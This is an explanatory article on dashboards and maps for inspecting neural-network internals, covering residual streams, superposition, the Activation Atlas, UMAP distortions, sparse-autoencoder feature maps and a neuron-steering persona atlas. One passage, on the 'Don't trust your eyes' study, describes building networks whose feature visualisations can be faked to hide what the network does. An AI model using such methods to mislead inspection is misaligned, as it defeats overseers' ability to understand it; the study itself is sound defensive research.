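# Dashboards for Inspecting the Internals of Very Large Neural Networks

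## How a neural network's internal state differs from a program's

An interpretability dashboard is an interface that shows people what is happening inside a neural network, such as what a single internal unit responds to, how thousands or millions of units relate to one another, or which units produced a particular answer. These dashboards belong to mechanistic interpretability, a research field that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe as the study of how a model computes its behaviour, as opposed to testing that behaviour from outside. Thomas Fel, a researcher on vision models, says in Harvard's *‘A beautiful puzzle’* that he would rather call such a model a "glass box" than a black box, because whoever holds the model can see all of its numbers but doesn't know what they mean.

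Suppose a programmer stops an ordinary payroll program with a debugger, a tool that freezes a running program and displays its contents. The screen lists the decimal amount `gross_pay` as 4,200.00, the true-or-false value `is_exempt` as false, and the whole number `tax_band` as 3. It also lists the call stack, the chain of functions that led to this point, in which `run_month` called `pay_employee`, which called `compute_tax`. Somebody who had never seen the program could guess within a minute what it was doing.

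When someone pauses a language model halfway through processing a word, the screen shows a list of several thousand decimal numbers, such as 0.31, −1.07 and 0.02. The numbers have no names and are all of the same type. Each later layer has another list of the same length. The closest equivalent to a call stack is the current layer and word position, which would look the same whether the model was translating a poem or adding up an invoice.

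### Weights, activations and the residual stream

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its weights, or parameters, are the numbers set during training. They determine what the network computes and stay the same from one input to the next. Activations are the numbers the network computes while processing a particular input, so changing one word of the prompt changes them.

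Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information between tokens, so the vector for "it" can take in information about the noun that "it" refers to. The MLP then processes each token separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix of weights, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original width. The outputs of the nonlinear function are the activations of the network's neurons, with one activation per neuron for each token.

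Both parts add their result to the vector and leave what was there in place. If h is the vector that enters a layer, then, in the notation of Barez and colleagues slightly simplified,

h′ = h + Attn(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, so the stream at layer 30 equals the token's starting vector plus everything the layers up to that point have added. (The equations leave out a rescaling step inside each layer.) Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can split it into the contributions of separate components. But it is also hard to interpret, because a single list of numbers combines the results of thirty layers.

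### The size of one model's state

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2 Base*, the release page for an openly downloadable model from a Chinese company, gives one trillion parameters, 61 layers, a vector width of 7,168 and a context (the longest text the model can process at once) of 128K tokens. Interpretability researchers do work on models of this family: Goodfire's *Interpretability infra at frontier scale* describes how that company extended its tools to Kimi K2 Thinking, a sibling model. One reading of the residual stream after each layer comes to

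7,168 × 61 = 437,248 numbers per token.

A full context of 131,072 tokens therefore has about 57.3 billion of these values. At two bytes each, they take up roughly 115 gigabytes for a single prompt.

Even this count is low, because it leaves out the neurons. Kimi K2 is a mixture-of-experts model. In 60 of its 61 layers, 384 small MLPs, called experts, replace one large MLP. A routing step picks 8 of them for each token, and one further expert handles every token. NVIDIA's *bridge.models.kimi.kimi_provider*, a settings page for software that runs the model, confirms the depth and width and lists 18,432 neurons in the one layer without experts and 2,048 in each expert. The model therefore has about 47.3 million neurons, of which about 1.12 million produce an activation for any one token. Each of the 64 attention heads in every layer also assigns a weight to every token it can attend to, which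 adds another 512 million numbers for the last token of a full context.

Goodfire notes that Anthropic deliberately used a toy model with one layer and 512 neurons for its influential 2023 study of a language model's internals. Models are still getting larger. *kimi k3 bf16 tiny random*, a third-party page for a miniature test copy of the newer Kimi K3, lists 93 layers and 896 experts for the full model, with 16 experts chosen per token.

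### Names, places, branches and repairs

Size alone does not distinguish a neural network's internal state from a program's. A large database server also holds billions of values in memory, and engineers debug these servers every day.

The most obvious difference, and probably the least deep, is that a program's variables have names. A programmer chose the name `gross_pay`, and the compiler, the software that translates source code into machine instructions, kept a table linking that name to a place in memory. Nobody named the 7,168 coordinates of the residual stream, so each is identified only by an index, such as 4,017.

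Finding where a value is stored is harder. The payroll program keeps `gross_pay` at one address, and every instruction that uses it refers to that address, but a network can spread a value over many coordinates. For example, a vector might have two coordinates, p + q and p − q, where p measures how plural a word is and q measures how strongly it refers to the past. Neither coordinate alone reveals either property, but their sum is 2p and their difference is 2q. Each property lies along a direction, which is a fixed pattern of proportions across the coordinates.

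*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) argues that there is no reason to prefer the residual stream's coordinates over any other directions. Applying any rotation to all the vectors, and the opposite rotation inside the weights that read them, leaves the model's behavior unchanged but puts different numbers in the individual coordinates. The paper therefore says that the stream has no privileged basis. MLP neurons do have one, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately and a rotation would change its result. This makes a property more likely to line up with a neuron but doesn't guarantee it.

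A network can also represent a property to varying degrees. In a program, a variable such as `is_exempt` is either true or false, and code that tests it takes one path or the other. A residual-stream vector may point strongly or faintly towards "this text is French", and later layers multiply whatever amount is there. Anyone who builds a display has to choose a cut-off below which the property counts as absent, and that choice changes what the display shows. Programs also hold graded quantities, such as a salary, but it is rarely unclear whether a program is representing a salary at all.

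Programs also branch. `compute_tax` runs one block of code for exempt employees and another for everyone else, so a record of which lines ran explains a good part of the result. A standard transformer does the same multiplications in the same order for every token. Kimi K2's experts are a partial exception, and a log of which experts handled which token is a kind of execution trace, though a much less informative one than a programmer would have. Graded scores learned in training determine which experts run, so there is no written condition to read. Each layer can combine 8 of its 384 experts in about ten quadrillion ways, and a reader of the log would still have to find out what each expert does.

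The payroll program also has an intention behind it. Somebody wrote down what it should do, in a specification, a comment or at least the variable names, and a bug is a departure from that. Emmanuel Ameisen, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, said on an O'Reilly podcast that language models are not written like this and are "almost grown". Moonshot AI's engineers chose the number of layers and trained the network on 15.5 trillion tokens, but they did not choose any of its trillion weights individually, so there is no record of what a given weight is for.

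This difference affects how each can be repaired. When a tax rate changes, a programmer edits one line and can be fairly confident that the rest of the program will behave as before. Developers usually correct an unwanted behaviour in a language model with more training, which changes a great many weights at once. Researchers have also tried changing weights only where they had located a mechanism, but Barez and colleagues caution that even an experimentally confirmed mechanism does not automatically give reliable control over the behaviour. One reason they give is the "hydra effect", in which other components partly compensate for one that a researcher has disabled.

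### What is easier with a network

In one respect, a neural network is easier to inspect than many programs. A payroll system depends on databases, clocks and other companies' servers, which a debugger attached to one process cannot inspect. A language model's computation on a given text depends only on the weights and the tokens, apart from small rounding differences between machines. An engineer who has the weights can record every activation, a level of access that neuroscientists don't have to a living brain. Moonshot AI released Kimi K2's weights under a permissive licence, so anyone with enough hardware can record its activations.

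The engineer can also overwrite any activation in the middle of a run, let the later layers continue from the new value, and compare the output with the original. Researchers call this steering, and they use it to test guesses about what an internal unit does. Ameisen described an experiment in which his team found neurons that became active when a prompt named a famous person. When the researchers forced those neurons on for an invented name, the model stopped replying that it didn't know and answered the question anyway.

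Debuggers also let programmers overwrite variables, but a program will often crash on an impossible value, which shows that something is wrong. A network produces some output from any list of numbers. This makes such experiments easy to run, but they require care because a large enough change can push the network into a state that no real text would cause.

### A compiled program without its names

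The comparison so far has assumed that the program's variable names are available, but a debugger can show `gross_pay` only because the compiler saved the name. Companies often strip these names out before they ship software, leaving machine instructions and memory full of unlabelled bytes. A reverse engineer who pauses a stripped payroll program sees something much closer to the language model's list of numbers.

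Chris Olah's informal essay *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022) compares a neural network to a compiled computer program. The network's weights correspond to the program binary, its architecture to the processor that runs the binary, its activations to the contents of memory, and a neuron or direction to a variable. A reverse engineer must first divide memory into pieces that she can understand separately, then work out what each piece represents. Olah argues that interpretability researchers must do the same with activations, and that finding understandable units is arguably the central task of the field.

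His argument for this starts with the number of possible inputs. Kimi K2's vocabulary has about 160,000 tokens, so there are around 10^52 possible prompts of just ten tokens, and nobody can understand a model by trying them all. Reverse engineers have the same problem with programs, but they can study the code, which is a finite description of what the program does on every input. A network's weights are a finite description too. But a reader can't understand an instruction such as y = x + 5 without knowing what x and y are. Similarly, a weight specifies how strongly one activation affects another, so a reader has to know what the two activations represent to understand it.

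Neural networks and programs are also alike in how their memory is laid out. Olah notes that most bytes in a program's memory hold one thing each, partly because processors have instructions that operate on whole bytes. He thinks the nonlinear function in an MLP similarly encourages each neuron to hold one thing, though he concedes that many clearly don't.

Of the differences listed above, the lack of names only reflects how programmers ship software. The others remain, and three of them limit the comparison. First, a stripped binary once had a source file, so a reverse engineer's guess that some address holds a salary is right or wrong, and she could check it if the source turned up. Kimi K2 never had a source file, and researchers do not even agree on what the correct pieces would be in principle. Second, hardware fixes the smallest pieces of a program's memory in advance, while the directions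 in a vector form a continuum with no marked boundaries. Third, a working program does not keep two variables at the same address while both are in use, but a network may well store several properties in overlapping directions, even though this causes errors.

Because of differences like these, Ameisen's team watches which parts of a network become active in which contexts, switches a part off, and checks whether the behaviour stops. He compares this to studying how a mouse works, and says people mostly wouldn't analyse a program this way. Olah points out that engineers do eventually understand binaries as large as an operating system. This is somewhat encouraging, but those engineers knew that the binaries were designed by people who shared their habits. His essay describes the task more convincingly than it shows that anyone can finish it.

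### Reading activations and reading weights

The same comparison explains why there are two different ways to look inside a network. Reading activations is like watching a program run. The observer sees real values in context, but only for the inputs someone chose to try, and misses any mechanism those inputs don't trigger. Reading weights is like reading the program's code, which covers every input.

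Most dashboards show activations because, as Olah explains, weights only make sense to someone who already knows what they connect. Some recent work analyzes the weights directly. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) writes a network's weights as a sum of simpler pieces, chosen so that any one input needs only a few of them. On toy models whose mechanisms the researchers already knew, the method identified those mechanisms better than its predecessor had. The networks were still small, only slightly larger and more complex than the earlier method could handle. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) takes the same approach and defends it by arguing that any combination of the pieces is still a set of weights the original architecture could run, so researchers need not guess beforehand what form the computation takes. Nobody has yet decomposed the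 weights of a trillion-parameter model this way, and activations remain the practical thing to inspect in models of that size.

### Features, polysemantic neurons and superposition

The pieces that researchers hope to find are called features. A feature is a direction in activation space that researchers take to represent one property of the input or the computation, such as "this text is French" or "a bracket is open". For a direction to count as a feature, Barez and colleagues require that the activation along it predicts the property and that changing this activation changes the behaviour associated with the property. Researchers have found a direction that pushes a language model towards or away from refusing a request, but Barez and colleagues caution that this does not show that the model represents refusal only there.

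A feature is hard to define more strictly. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and preferred to call a feature a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron of its own, though they admitted that this is slightly circular. Another definition counts any function of the input as a feature, but that would make "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat", which seems wrong. The third requires a feature to be a concept that people understand, which would exclude whatever a protein-folding model may have learned about chemistry that no chemist has noticed.

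Neural networks often do not devote a separate neuron to each property. Some neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. A well-known example in the image network InceptionV1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A dashboard page that lists the inputs that most strongly activate such a neuron will show a mixture, and a reader who sees only the first few examples may miss some of what the neuron responds to.

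One hypothesis, called superposition, is that this happens because a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons. A space with n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. Features in almost perpendicular directions interfere with each other slightly, which does little harm as long as few features are active at once.

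Elhage and colleagues showed this happening in a network small enough to draw. They trained it to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them, using a final function that sets negative numbers to zero. When all the features were always active, the network kept only the two most important, at right angles to each other. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, it kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent from 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

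In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so when one feature is active at strength 1, measuring along the direction of an absent neighbour gives the cosine of 72 degrees, about 0.31. A small negative offset can cancel this. Along the two farther directions the measurement is −0.81, which the nonlinear function removes. If two non-neighbouring features are active together, each measures only 0.19, while the absent feature between them measures 0.62 and so wrongly appears stronger than either. But if each feature is absent nine times in ten, independently of the rest, two or more occur together in only about 8% of inputs, and the benefit to the network of representing three extra features may outweigh these errors.

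Large language models may not do the same, as Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear what to generalise from their toy networks to real ones. The superposition hypothesis still shaped much of the work that followed, and it is the main reason for sparse autoencoders, which are second networks trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Some researchers have since challenged the hypothesis. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that ordinary MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as the ones sparse autoencoders produce. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes the Goodfire researcher Nick Cammarata as denying that superposition made neurons polysemantic in the early models.

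### Interpretability views and training charts

Engineers already use dashboards to monitor the training of large models, but these differ from dashboards for inspecting a model's internals. The most important line on a training dashboard is usually the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token of its training text. Other lines show how busy the processors are, how much memory is free, or how fast the model is processing tokens. Such charts can support a claim like Moonshot AI's that it trained Kimi K2 with "zero training instability", and an engineer could check that claim without knowing what a single neuron responds to.

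An interpretability view helps readers work out what a particular part of a network represents or does. For example, one page on Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts feature dashboards, covers feature 8,970 of about 65,000 that a sparse autoencoder extracted from layer 32 of the language model Qwen3-32B. Another language model generated the feature's label, "clamping", and the page draws its evidence from 16,384 prompts of 128 tokens each, or about 2.1 million tokens. The page has no time axis or target value. Readers use it to find out what the feature responds to and whether the label fits.

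Some of the numbers engineers monitor during training come from inside the network. For instance, they may chart the largest activation in each layer to catch a run that is about to fail. A loss curve can show that something went wrong at step 40,000, but neither chart shows whether the network had by then learned French or a habit of flattering its users.

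## The Activation Atlas and later maps of whole networks

Each Neuronpedia page covers one feature, so reading all 65,000 or so pages for that one layer of Qwen3-32B would teach a great deal about individual features but rather little about how they relate to one another. Maps are meant to show those relationships by placing thousands of features or activations on one screen, with similar ones close together. *Activation Atlas* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019), from a team at OpenAI and Google, presented the best-known early example, a map of an image classifier.

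### Building an atlas from a million images

The classifier was InceptionV1, which Google researchers had trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet collection. Each layer covers the image with a grid of overlapping patches, which take the place of tokens, and computes a list of activations for each patch. In the layer mixed4c, the grid is 14 by 14 and each patch has 512 activations, one per neuron. Carter and colleagues turned these lists into a map in four steps.

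1. They ran a million images through the network and kept the activations of one randomly chosen patch from each. For mixed4c, this gave a million vectors of 512 numbers.
2. They used UMAP, a standard algorithm for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions, to give every vector a position on a flat page, with similar vectors near each other.
3. They laid a grid over the page and averaged all the vectors that fell within each cell. On a grid of 40 by 40 cells, that would be 625 vectors per cell on average, though the real cells are very uneven and some are empty.
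4. For each cell, they synthesised an image. The procedure starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels so that the network's activations come closer to the cell's average vector.

The last step is a form of feature visualisation, which means making an image that strongly produces a chosen activation. The result is a large sheet of small, dreamlike pictures in which electronics, buildings, food, animal ears and watery backgrounds each have their own region and blend into one another. These groupings come from the network's activations and were not specified in advance. However, a different set of images would have produced a different sheet, and anything the network computes only on unusual images would be missing.

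Carter and colleagues also estimated how much each cell's average vector supports each of the 1,000 categories. This let them draw smaller atlases comparing two categories, such as frying pans and woks. Much of that comparison was unsurprising, since woks are rounder and deeper, but some of the pictures that favoured "wok" looked like noodles.

A picture that looks like noodles is only a hint, so the team tested it by pasting a photograph of noodles into the corner of frying-pan images. According to OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing Activation Atlases* (2019), this fooled the classifier 45% of the time. Other pasted objects, chosen with the atlas's help, worked up to 93% of the time. The noodle error is more instructive because noodles often appear with woks in photographs. The network had learned a correlation that helped in training but had nothing to do with the shape of the pan. The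 45% figure makes the example convincing because it measures the classifier's behaviour and doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation of a blurry picture.

### How much people learn from synthesised pictures

OpenAI followed the atlas in 2020 with OpenAI Microscope, a public catalogue of synthesised pictures for every significant layer and neuron of eight well-studied image networks. Microscope gave each neuron its own page instead of averaging over many activations as the atlas did. Both relied on people being able to tell from a synthesised picture what the network responds to, and at that time few people had measured whether they could.

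Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) tested how well reference images help people predict what activates a unit in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. They showed participants images that activated one unit of InceptionV1 strongly and others that activated it weakly. Participants then had to pick which of two new photographs activated the unit strongly, so chance was 50%. They were right 82% of the time with synthesised reference images and 92% with photographs from the dataset, which the researchers had included as a simple baseline. They also answered faster and more confidently with the photographs. With only one reference image, accuracy fell to 65% for synthesised images and 73% for photographs. Experts and lay people showed the same pattern.

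So the synthesised pictures are informative, but less so than a row of photographs, which takes almost no effort to produce. The task was also fairly easy, because it contrasted a strong activation with a weak one. A participant could succeed by noticing that a unit responds to furry things, without learning whether it distinguishes dogs from bears.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) used the same kind of task to test whether image networks had become easier to interpret as they grew. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* covers 767 units from nine networks and more than 120,000 human responses. Neither larger networks nor larger training sets helped. No newer network was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, by then almost a decade old, and the most recent designs were, if anything, harder. A designer therefore can't count on units becoming clearer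 as models improve. The study tested only individual units in image networks, so it doesn't show whether the same is true of language models or of features extracted by sparse autoencoders.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) raised a more basic objection in *Don't trust your eyes*. They built networks that behaved normally on photographs while the synthesised picture for a unit showed whatever the researchers wanted. This works because synthesised images don't look much like photographs, so a few added components can tell them apart and send each kind down a different path. Somebody could use this method to hide what a network does. The researchers also found a milder version of the problem in ordinary, unmodified networks, which process synthesised images quite differently from natural ones through many of their layers. They also argue mathematically that finding the input with the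 highest activation reveals very little about how a unit responds to other inputs, unless one already knows a lot about the function it computes.

People can disagree about what a picture shows even when it is faithful. For instance, InceptionV1's cat-and-car neuron may simply respond to a pointed, V-shaped contour. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* summarises this 2026 reinterpretation by Nick Cammarata.

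### What a flat map does to distances

The pictures and positions in an atlas are both sources of error, and the problem with positions also affects every later map that uses UMAP or a similar method.

Four features whose directions are all perpendicular are unrelated to one another. If each is a vector of length 1, every pair is the same distance apart, √2 or about 1.41. A flat drawing can't show this, because at most three points in a plane can all be the same distance from one another. The closest it can come is a square, whose diagonals are 41% longer than its sides. A reader of the square would wrongly conclude that each feature resembles two of the others more than the third.

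Crowding is a related problem. In two dimensions, at most six points can lie at distance 1 from a central point while staying at least 1 away from each other. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a feature can have a huge number of close neighbours that are not close to each other. A two-dimensional map has to push some of them away from the centre or squeeze them together.

UMAP deals with this by giving up on most distances and trying to preserve neighbours. For each point i it finds a fixed number of nearest neighbours, k, and gives the link to neighbour j a strength of

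w(i→j) = exp(−(d_ij − ρ_i) / σ_i)

where d_ij is the true distance between the points, ρ_i is the distance from i to its closest neighbour, and σ_i is a scale that the algorithm sets separately for each point so that its link strengths add up to the same total. It then arranges the points on the page by pulling linked points together and pushing random pairs apart.

In this formula, the closest neighbour always gets a strength of 1, however far away it is, so a feature that resembles no other is still linked to another feature. Because σ_i adapts to each point's surroundings, a tight group and a loose one can look equally dense. The width of a cluster and the gap between two clusters are therefore poor guides to similarity. The layout also depends partly on random choices, so a second run can put the same cluster on the other side of the page.

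In the Activation Atlas, a misplaced vector contributes to the wrong cell's average. If two unlike groups of activations land in one cell, the synthesised image shows a blend that the network may never produce on a real photograph. Each cell averages hundreds of vectors, so a few strays matter little, but the image for a cell on the border between regions may be less reliable.

### Maps of language-model features

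For language models, researchers have mostly mapped features from sparse autoencoders. These maps usually use dots instead of the atlas's pictures, and each dot has a label that a language model wrote after reading texts that activated the feature.

*Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025), an interactive tutorial from PAIR, a Google group that works on how people and AI systems interact, includes such a map. Each dot is one of 16,384 features from Gemma Scope, a set of sparse autoencoders that Google DeepMind trained on its open Gemma models. UMAP positions the dots, a clustering algorithm colours them, and a language model names the clusters. Readers can hover over a dot to see its label, or search for a topic.

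Hussein and colleagues mainly point out that many features on the map concern programming, which they attribute to the training data. That is plausible, but the map shows how many entries the autoencoder's dictionary contains, not how often the model uses them, and a dictionary of a different size might divide code more or less finely. The tutorial doesn't discuss distortion or explain whether nearby dots have similar directions inside the model or only similar labels, which can differ a good deal.

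*Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) begins with the problem of distortion. Its tool, SAE Semantic Explorer, covers about 65,000 features in each of the 26 layers of the model Gemma 2 2B, about 1.7 million in total, but never draws them all. The user first loads a list of concepts. One list has 1,448 everyday things in 53 categories, such as mammals and food, and another has 1,683 academic subjects. The tool then fetches the features whose labels resemble a concept on the list, using a similarity threshold that is 0.5 by default and can be changed.

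Next to a UMAP view of the selected features, the tool draws a ball mapper graph. It chooses some features as centres and draws a ball of fixed radius around each in the original high-dimensional space, until the balls contain every feature. Each ball becomes a node, and a line joins two nodes if their balls share a feature. If any ball holds more than five features, the tool shrinks the radius by a tenth and starts again.

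Each node in this graph groups features that are close together in the original space, because the tool measured the distances before flattening anything. For example, three features about music albums share a node. Two of them are each other's nearest neighbours in the original space, but the UMAP view misrepresents how close they are. Another node contains features for sugar, honey and bee, and sits on the boundary between food and animals. One of the two available layouts takes the nodes' screen positions from UMAP, so those positions can mislead, but the lines between nodes are still reliable.

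The two views also differ in their large-scale structure. In UMAP, the features for everyday things form one dense mass in the early layers, split into two big clusters in the middle layers and merge again towards the end. Yan and colleagues interpret this as a model moving from general representations to specialised ones and then combining them. But the ball mapper graph shows several smaller clusters in the middle layers, which suggests the two clusters are at least partly a product of UMAP's flattening, so the three-stage interpretation is tentative.

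A graph of a whole layer would be unreadable because, with at most five features per node, 65,000 features would need at least 13,000 nodes. Choosing concepts in advance keeps the graph small, but the user sees only the concepts someone thought to list. The selection also relies on the automatic labels, which Yan and colleagues name as a key limitation. They give a few worked examples but don't report testing whether the tool helps people reach correct conclusions.

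A third system, Concept Explorer, keeps the whole set of features and shows it at several levels of detail. In *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026) demonstrate it on 36,864 features from one layer of SmolLM2, a very small language model. They ran 1.7 million sentences through the model and kept the 16 passages that activated each feature most. GPT-5 mini used those passages to write a short description of each feature, and a text-embedding model turned each description into a vector for the system to map.

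An algorithm called HUMAP builds the levels. It links each description to its nearest neighbours, then simulates random walks along these links, with stronger links more likely to be followed. The descriptions visited most often become landmarks and form the next level up. Repeating the procedure on the landmarks gives a still coarser level. Each landmark represents a set of descriptions below it, called its region of influence. When a user selects a landmark from the sparse starting map, the system draws a new map of the features in its region. For example, one landmark for symbols and markers expands into 20 features, which separate into programming tokens, placeholder markers and list separators.

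This reduces clutter considerably, because a new map of 20 points has far fewer conflicting distances to reconcile than a map of 36,864. UMAP still draws every level, though, so the distortions described above can appear at each one. They particularly affect the system's suggestion to treat points far from any dense group as candidates for rare concepts, since UMAP doesn't reliably preserve that kind of distance. The other main clue to rarity is a small region of influence, which means that few features have a similar description. A concept that is "rare" in this sense may still be common in text. For example, one of the rare features that Marcílio-Jr and Eler found responds to dashes and list markers.

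The bigger worry is that Concept Explorer maps features by their descriptions and never uses their directions in the model. Two features with similar descriptions appear together even if the model uses them for different purposes, and a wrong description puts a feature in the wrong neighbourhood. This is visible in the published results, where some descriptions mention the double angle brackets that the prompt to GPT-5 mini used to mark each active token. The description of feature 9,529, for example, refers to interface words "highlighted with double-angle-bracket markup". The group of "placeholder markers" on the map includes the brackets too. It is hard to be certain without the original passages, but the labelling prompt probably created part of that group.

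The only evidence Marcílio-Jr and Eler offer that Concept Explorer works is this tour of SmolLM2. They ran no user study, and the demonstration has fewer than 40,000 features, although they designed the system for millions. None of the three language-model maps has produced a result like the noodle one, in which researchers used a pattern on the map to predict behaviour and then counted how often the prediction held. A search box may work better for someone who already knows which concept she wants.

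### An atlas of what neurons do when pushed

The maps described so far arrange units by resemblance. The Neuron Persona Library's 2026 website, *What Qwen3-8B says it is when one neuron is pushed*, arranges them by how the model's output changes when a neuron is pushed up or down. It covers all 442,368 MLP neurons in Qwen3-8B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba that has 36 layers with 12,288 of these neurons in each. The site shows how the model answers "Who are you?" with each neuron pushed in either direction.

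The site credits the idea to earlier single-neuron experiments by someone who goes by Sauers. The historian Benjamin Breen built a similar site for another model, and in the credits of *Who does Talkie say it is?* he names Joshua Fonseca Rivera as the library's maker.

When no neuron is pushed, Qwen3-8B replies that it is Qwen, a large language model developed by Alibaba Cloud. In 34,220 of the 884,736 pushed runs, or 3.9%, it claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. With neuron 271 of layer 7 pushed up, it answered "I am a smallpox virus." Another 35,074 replies were off topic. Claude Haiku 5.5, a model from Anthropic, sorted the replies into categories and scored each for weirdness and coherence. The atlas page draws each layer as a square and each neuron as a dot, coloured by the category of its reply. The layout is not projected from a higher dimension, so it doesn't distort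 distances. The closeness of two dots has no meaning, because the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary.

What counts as a push needs some explanation. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe an MLP neuron as something that adds one fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by the neuron's activation. If that fixed vector is w and the residual stream is h, the library replaces h with

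h ± α · r · w / ‖w‖

Here ‖w‖ is the length of w, r is the typical length of the residual stream at that layer, and α is the strength. Dividing by ‖w‖ gives every neuron a push of the same size, no matter how much it normally contributes.

The library starts at α = 1.25, which makes the added vector a quarter longer than the vector it is added to. If the two are roughly perpendicular, as most pairs of directions in such a space are, the cosine between the old and new vectors is 1/√(1 + 1.25²), or about 0.62. Later layers rescale their input, so they receive the original content at about 62% of its former strength, and the rest of the vector is the neuron's direction. When a reply is incoherent, the library tries again at 1.0, 0.75 and finally 0.5, and keeps the coherent reply with the largest α. It needed 1,891,603 replies in all, an average of more than two per run, because the first reply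 was often incoherent.

A push this large can put the network in an unrealistic state, as any big overwrite can, and Breen warns of this in his own version. The direction of the push may also be unnatural. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that contributes to the output "John" both for a password-cracking tool and for the fourth Gospel's author, but only when its activation is negative. Pushing such a neuron down exaggerates its usual effect, while pushing it up does the opposite of what it usually does, yet this kind of atlas shows both replies in the same way.

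The persona may also have little to do with the neuron. *The Assistant Axis*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, reports that several models have a direction in activation space that tracks how closely they are behaving like the usual helpful assistant. Pushing a model away from the assistant end makes it more likely to identify as something else. Many of the library's neurons could work this way, moving the model away from the assistant so that the rest of the context determines which character it adopts. To separate the two explanations, one could push the model by the same amount in random directions and count the personas. The library's method does not include this comparison, so there is no way to tell whether 3.9% is high.

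According to the library, about a third of replies under strong pushes change when the only difference is the batch, the set of other prompts the hardware processes at the same time. Personas that are already clear are more stable, and 536 of 580 reappeared when the site reran them in three different batches. No person has checked the labels.

Breen's site shows how much the count depends on the model's usual answer. His model, Talkie, has 13 billion parameters and learned only from text written before 1931. When asked who it is, it normally answers as a person of that time, so a reply from a mayor or a blacksmith doesn't show that pushing a neuron had any effect. Breen tried 400 random neurons out of nearly 548,000, then concentrated on the layers that looked promising. He says the resulting proportions don't estimate anything about the whole model, and he treats a surprising reply as a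 lead to follow up.

That is probably the right way to use the Qwen library as well. Its completeness is an advantage because anyone can look up any neuron and nobody chose the examples. It shows that pushing some single neurons hard enough can change how Qwen3-8B answers one question. It can't show that those neurons contribute to the model's ordinary sense of being an assistant, and a neuron that changed nothing when pushed may still matter in combination with others. The reply alone isn't enough to tell whether neuron 271 of layer 7 has any connection with smallpox, so someone would have to look at the texts that activate it.

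## Anthropic's feature dashboards

A feature dashboard gathers such texts on one page, along with other evidence about what a unit responds to and what it does. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) published a dashboard for every feature in 90 dictionaries, where a dictionary is the set of features that one sparse autoencoder learns. They studied Anthropic's one-layer toy model, in which a single neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

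### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder takes one layer's activations for one token, turns them into a longer list of numbers that are mostly zero, and tries to rebuild the original activations from that list. If x is the vector of activations, the calculation is

x̄ = x − b_d

f = ReLU(W_e x̄ + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

Subtracting the fixed offset b_d centres the data. The encoder W_e is a matrix with one row per feature, and b_e is another offset. ReLU replaces negative results with zero, so f contains one non-negative activation per feature. Each column of the decoder W_d is one feature's direction and has length 1. The reconstruction x̂ adds up these directions, each multiplied by its feature's activation.

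Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss as small as possible, on average, over many tokens:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i

The squared distance is the reconstruction error. The sum of the feature activations is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets how much it counts.

Suppose a layer has two activations and a dictionary has three features, with directions d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.6, 0.8) and d₃ = (−0.6, −0.8). The offsets are zero and the encoder rows equal the directions. For x = (−1.2, 1.6), the encoder computes −1.2, 2.0 and −0.56, and ReLU turns these into f = (0, 2, 0). The reconstruction 2d₂ is exactly x. The mixture 1.2d₁ + 3d₂ + d₃ also equals x, but its activations sum to 5.2 instead of 2. With λ = 0.2, the sparsity penalty is 1.04 for the mixture and 0.40 for the single feature, so training favours the single feature.

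As a side effect, the penalty makes the autoencoder produce activations that are slightly too small. Lowering the active feature from 2 to 1.9 adds an error of 0.01 but reduces the penalty by 0.02. The autoencoder can also make larger errors when features overlap. If d₁ and d₂ are both present at strength 1, then x = (0.4, 0.8), and this encoder gives each a strength of only 0.4. Bricken and colleagues let the encoder's weights differ from the decoder's and found that training then produced encoder weights that reduced confusion between similar features.

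Neither part of the loss involves meaning or the words the model goes on to predict. So if a feature that activates on Arabic text also makes Arabic text more likely, that is independent evidence that the model uses the feature.

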